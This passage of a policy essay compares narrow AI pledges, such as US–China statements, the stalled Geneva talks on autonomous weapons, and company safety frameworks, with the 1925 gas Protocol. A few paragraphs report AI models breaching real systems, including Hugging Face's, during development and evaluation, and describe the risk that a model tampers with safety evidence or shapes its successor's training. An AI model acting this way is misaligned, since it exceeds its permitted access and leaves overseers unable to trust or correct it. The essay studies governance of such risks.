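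Lists of signed treaties also leave out the failures, so comparing treaties makes narrow pledges look safer than they are. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of dealings between rivals, includes some of these failures. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and the Soviet Union rejected the idea within two weeks. The study also covers the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. The parties hurried to finish tests before it started, and after it collapsed in 1961 the two superpowers carried out 244 tests in two years.

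Another problem is that some weapons are easier to ban than others. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that have little military value. Governments will tend to accept both an early narrow ban and a later full ban on such weapons, even if the first did nothing to bring about the second. This could explain much of the difference between biological and chemical weapons, and it makes the quick progress on cluster munitions a poor guide to weapons that the major powers consider essential.

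The dates of the fuller bans suggest that their timing depended more on world politics than on the narrow rules. States signed the chemical, nuclear test and landmine bans between January 1993 and December 1997, although the narrow rules before them dated from 1925, 1963 and 1980. The length of each wait therefore depended mostly on how long before the 1990s the narrow rule was adopted. The biological convention of 1972 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008 fall outside that period, but governments agreed to the first without inspections and to the second without the largest military powers.

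## Narrow AI pledges and how far the precedent applies

Governments and companies have made narrow pledges about AI. The governments' pledges mostly concern its use in war, as the Protocol did with chemical and biological weapons. Companies have gone further and promised to hold back development in some circumstances, but with conditions that resemble the reservations states attached to the Protocol.

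### What China and the United States have agreed

The AI pledge most like the 1925 ban dates from 16 November 2024, when President Joe Biden met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents agreed that people, and not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The pledge covers only that decision, so either country can still use AI to look for incoming missiles or draw up target lists, and can build whatever systems it likes. It also has less legal force than the Protocol, because it is a political statement and not a treaty.

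Almost two years later, after Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They had already held a first exchange on AI during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). None of this limits what either country may do, though a working channel would let each raise complaints with the other.

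Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in three ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved.

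The first of these rules requires a person to take part when a drone picks out a single truck, while the last would let a general order an offensive and leave the drones to choose targets for the rest of it. Bessent cited no joint text that would settle which rule applies, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration in Shenzhen that day, but the full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and does not mention AI.

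### How the autonomous weapons talks lost the word "negotiate"

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, and in the autumn of 2026 most members wanted to start writing a treaty. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the committees at the November review conference, circulated a draft mandate for a new protocol. It set aside fifteen days a year for negotiations in 2027 and 2028. Seven countries had proposed a faster schedule, with twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

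On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

That majority could not decide the outcome in Geneva, because the CCW works by consensus. The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia delayed it that day by blocking the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was then weakened. By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets. On Friday the proposed treaty became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still negotiate an instrument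 that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold plainly favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States. But by his account, Russia made the final objections, while the United States had helped to weaken the text earlier and in a preparatory meeting in September.

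Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Delegates in Geneva had the same difficulty in May 1925, but President Coolidge's threat to hold his own conference helped overcome it. In 2026 the American government was among the opponents, and no other government could apply the same pressure. A treaty outside the CCW, like the Ottawa and Oslo treaties, is still possible, but Russia and the United States could ignore it.

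### What the companies have promised

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework that defines when the risk from a model becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The promise therefore covers development, which the Protocol did not restrict. But each company sets its own limits, and no outside body can enforce them.

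Anthropic's framework has changed a good deal since then. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. In the version in force since 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a British research centre, identifies a collective action problem as the main justification. The danger depends on what every leading developer does, and if a careful one stops while others carry on, the careless ones determine the pace of development.

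The policy still promises delays for models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same case, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their level of safety.

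No such promise covers the situation that worries people most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic writes only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not list.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safeguard requirements. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September *Path to Astra*, its safety assessment of a new model, still linked to the April 2025 update.

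### How these clauses compare with the reservations

Under its 1926 reservation, France would refrain from using gas until the other side used it. OpenAI's clause has the same structure, but the company must meet stricter conditions, which are closer to the ordinary law of reprisals than to France's open-ended right to retaliate. The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

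Anthropic's policy reverses the burden of proof. The promise to delay applies only when Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, and when the evidence is unclear, the company relies on its own judgement. A government with a comparable reservation in 1926 would have given up gas only once satisfied that its enemies had none, or that they all kept theirs under strict control.

The two kinds of clause also differ in who gets hurt. French gas would have fallen on the side that broke the ban, and that threat helped to deter a first attack. When a developer weakens its safeguards because a rival has done so, the risk falls on its own users and the public. The rival goes unpunished, and may even find its behaviour easier to defend once others have followed.

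Conditional promises still have an advantage over unconditional ones, because a company that promises to match careful competitors gives them a reason to show that they are careful. Anthropic's second promise might work this way if rivals could judge one another's safeguards, but the company concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information.

The clauses also don't fully predict what companies do. OpenAI paused two weeks of training in August 2026 and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It acted because of its own model's abilities, without waiting for competitors to stop. Britain likewise disposed of its last wartime gas weapons in the 1950s, though its reservation would have let it keep them.

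States attached reservations when they joined the Protocol, and most withdrew them decades later. Anthropic's policy changed in the opposite direction. It was largely unconditional when it began in September 2023, but 29 months later Anthropic made it depend on what competitors do, as the models became more powerful and the promise harder to keep.

### Proposals to limit development itself

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, which is less than the largest models of 2023 needed. It would monitor smaller runs down to 10<sup>22</sup> and stop research that made superintelligence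 easier to build. Inspectors would track advanced chips and check what their owners used them for. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not yet exist and that better training methods could undermine the limits.

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty that would let AI development continue as long as it passed inspection. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would submit their models, security and management to audits. An international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

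OpenAI has proposed something similar for the companies. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at a series of agreed thresholds that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or the pass mark.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected that its definitions would cover AI already in use, much as the export ban of 1925 threatened to cover ordinary chlorine. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better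 AI.

| Pledge or proposal | Act it limits | What it leaves free | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Deciding to use nuclear weapons without human control | Development and every other military use | Political statement |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Major military action without a human | Development, and perhaps smaller attacks | Bessent's description |
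| Autonomous weapons instrument | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | CCW members will "elaborate" it by consensus |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Development and deployment above each company's own risk limits | Anything the company judges tolerable | Voluntary |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Large-scale development that fails an audit | Smaller models, and large ones that pass | Proposal |
| Draft of Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | Existing models and small training runs | Proposal |
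| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Creating superintelligence or its listed precursors | AI outside its definitions, once the pause ends | Bill before Congress |

Governments' existing pledges limit how AI is used, and the measures that would bind developers from outside are still proposals. Companies have made their own promises about development, which they can rewrite themselves.

### Red lines first, or a full agreement first

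Some campaigners want governments to start with a short list of things AI must never do or be used for. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such a list by the end of 2026. The case for a short list is much the same as the case for the Protocol. Governments that disagree about how fast AI should develop may still agree that a machine should not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Four weeks before the deadline, the Shenzhen understanding is the closest the two leading powers have come to agreeing on a list, and it covers only military action.

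Scher and colleagues argue that if the greatest danger is that people will lose control of a superintelligent system, a rule about its use comes too late, and the agreement has to stop anyone from building it. On this view, a list of forbidden uses could do harm by making governments feel that they had dealt with the problem. The aftermath of the 1963 test ban somewhat supports that worry, but the Protocol's history supports it much less.

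In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) of the Center for European Policy Analysis doubts that any serious agreement is possible at present. He says an agreement needs a small number of parties who perceive the same threat and agree that it requires action. The Cuban missile crisis created a shared fear of nuclear war, and he sees nothing comparable for AI. He also suspects that China might enter talks to slow the United States down. He recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American arms and excluded its own.

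Lewis published this on 31 August 2026, when he thought China was unwilling to discuss the risks seriously. Within a month, China had held a first AI dialogue with the United States and agreed to the incident channel. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Lewis now looks too pessimistic about China's willingness to talk, but his doubt about a formal agreement has held up better, since the two governments have so far agreed to exchange views and have not begun to negotiate limits.

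The Geneva conference supports one of his conditions more than another. The large number of participants made agreement harder, but 163 countries had just voted for negotiations. The talks failed because two of the major nuclear powers did not want them.

### Whether the harm comes from use

A ban on using gas addressed most of the harm gas could do, because stored shells were dangerous mainly to the people who handled them. Disasters such as the one at Bari in 1943 were rare. AI in nuclear command and autonomous weapons is similar, because the harm comes when an army uses the system.

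General-purpose models can cause harm before they are deployed. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. No customer was using these models. A pledge not to deploy dangerous AI would have allowed every step that led to the breaches, much as the Protocol allowed Italy to test its sprayers and fill its bombs in 1935. The difference is that in the AI cases, the permitted activity itself did the damage.

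Anthropic expects one of the most serious risks to appear first inside AI companies. A model that its developer uses heavily could influence how the company trains the next one, or tamper with evidence about its safety. Theft is another danger that does not depend on the owner's intentions. Unlike a stolen gas shell, which can be fired only once, a stolen model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) could be copied without limit.

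For these risks, a narrow pledge would do more good if it limited one kind of development. Casar's ban on AI that builds better AI and a promise not to train a model above a certain size without outside monitoring are both narrow in this sense. The Protocol is no guide to how such a rule would fare. The 1963 test ban is a closer precedent, because it limited one part of developing a weapon and left the rest alone.

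### Whether anyone can see a violation

Outsiders could detect a gas attack far more easily than a gas factory. With AI, use may be harder to detect than development. A missile does the same damage whether a machine or a general launched it, and the wreckage from a drone strike seldom shows whether a person chose the target. An outsider would need the attacker's records to know whether a human had been "involved", and the attacker could alter them. The pledges between China and the United States concern use, as the Protocol did, but violations would be harder to detect than a gas attack.

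Large-scale training, by contrast, needs big buildings, a lot of electricity and advanced chips that few companies can make. Customs officers can recognise these chips, which they could not have done with war gases in 1925. The US government already controls exports of the chips. According to AsiaOne, in November 2026 the US allowed China to buy nothing more advanced than a second-tier Nvidia chip and was moving to restrict China's access to computing power in foreign data centres.

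But an inspector who finds a data centre still has to work out what it is doing, because the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Closer inspection might reveal military work or commercial secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms talks generally. A limit on computing power will also become less effective over time if developers learn to get the same results with less. It therefore seems easier to monitor the scale of AI development than gas production, but harder to establish what a particular system can do.

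### Dual use and private ownership

The later conventions' test of purpose works for a tonne of anthrax but badly for a general-purpose model, because its owner can always cite a peaceful purpose, usually sincerely. The same model may help one user with a vaccine and another with a weapon. Lewis recalls that restrictions on breweries were even considered in earlier efforts to control biological weapons, because brewing equipment could also grow germs. He also writes that nobody has used biological weapons apart from two small attacks, but this overlooks the plague that Japan spread in China.

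AI companies therefore tend to define danger by what a system can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophe. Such definitions are hard to keep stable. The company revised its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026, and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A treaty that copied such wording might soon produce disputes like the one over tear gas, with each government reading the rule to suit its own programme.

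Private companies own most of the leading models, whereas governments ran the gas programmes of the 1920s or ordered what they needed from industry. Private ownership makes some kinds of control easier, because a national law can bind a company without a treaty. Congress could regulate developers in the United States, though not Chinese ones. Private ownership also makes a pledge easier to change. Anthropic's board can alter its policy after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee it, and need not publish the new version before the day it takes effect. The company issued eight revisions in less than three years.

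Lewis warns against letting business leaders join talks as governments' equals, since this risks turning negotiations into seminars. The chemical weapons talks of the 1980s suggest a middle course, in which companies helped test and shape the inspections without becoming parties to the treaty.

### Retaliation without an equivalent

Fear of retaliation did more than the law to prevent gas warfare in Europe. A comparable deterrent is hard to find in AI. If one army lets machines choose targets, its enemy may do the same to keep up, but this gives neither a reason to return to human control. A company does not hurt a reckless rival by copying it. A state could threaten to cut off chips or impose sanctions, but these are not retaliation in kind, and the League's experience with Italy shows how reluctant governments can be to carry out such threats.

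Governments can still argue for building up their own strength. AsiaOne reports that Bessent, in the interview in which he praised the Shenzhen agreement, called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. War ministries once defended their stocks of gas in much the same way. A narrow pledge on AI could therefore leave both governments with a motive for stockpiling that helped build the gas arsenals, but without the deterrent those arsenals provided.

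### The time available

Governments may have less time to follow up a pledge on AI than they took to follow up the Protocol. In 2023, Oliver Guest, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, used the record of past arms control agreements to judge how quickly countries could agree on safety standards for training AI. He wrote before the Seoul commitments and the Biden-Xi statement, so his work is best read as an early attempt. Diplomats have produced newer timetables. Schialer allowed two years, with thirty days of meetings, for a single protocol on autonomous weapons, while the group of seven countries wanted to finish a draft in one year. Both timetables assumed that the major powers would take part willingly.

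AI has moved faster than either timetable. Axios notes that most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when its "critical" thresholds described abilities that no model had. On 1 September 2026 the company placed its Astra model at that level, the framework's highest, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This came less than three years after the original framework, whereas the final talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention alone took about nine years.

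The Protocol had decades to influence military doctrine before governments wrote the fuller treaties. If AI is becoming more dangerous every year, delay does more harm, as the model of growing harm illustrated, and a narrow pledge that takes a generation to have an effect may come too late. Rapid change also favours narrow agreements in one respect, because governments can conclude them quickly, and a limited rule in 2027 may prevent more harm than a complete one in 2036.

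### Keeping a narrow pledge from stalling

A narrow AI pledge could include the regular meetings that the Protocol lacked. Because models change so fast, annual meetings would make more sense than the five-yearly conferences common in arms control. But scheduled meetings don't guarantee negotiations. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, one government was able to keep the word "negotiate" out of the result. A pledge between China and the United States cannot avoid such a veto, but a wider agreement could let a large majority open negotiations while leaving each state free to reject the outcome.

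The mandate for the next negotiation also needs to be specific. Neither the 1972 promise of further talks on chemical weapons nor the 1963 promise to seek an end to all nuclear tests had a deadline. China and the United States could name the next subject, such as monitoring very large training runs, the officials responsible, and a date for the first draft. They could sign this mandate separately from any deal on chips or tariffs, so that a trade dispute would not end it. The Protocol survived the failure of the arms-trade treaty in the same way.

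Regular reports would give those negotiators useful information, but they should be compulsory, unlike those under the Biological Weapons Convention. The new incident channel could carry these reports, including reports of accidents during training and testing, since the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. For military systems, each side could agree to keep secure records of who authorised an attack and to let a neutral body examine them after a serious incident. When Ethiopia asked for an inquiry in 1936, no organisation had a duty to investigate.

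Companies could similarly tighten their competitor clauses by having an outside assessor decide whether a rival had released a dangerous system without safeguards. The old reservations on gas never required states to reconsider them. Under a competitor clause, any relaxation could lapse after a few months unless the assessor renewed it, so one careless release would not lower standards permanently.
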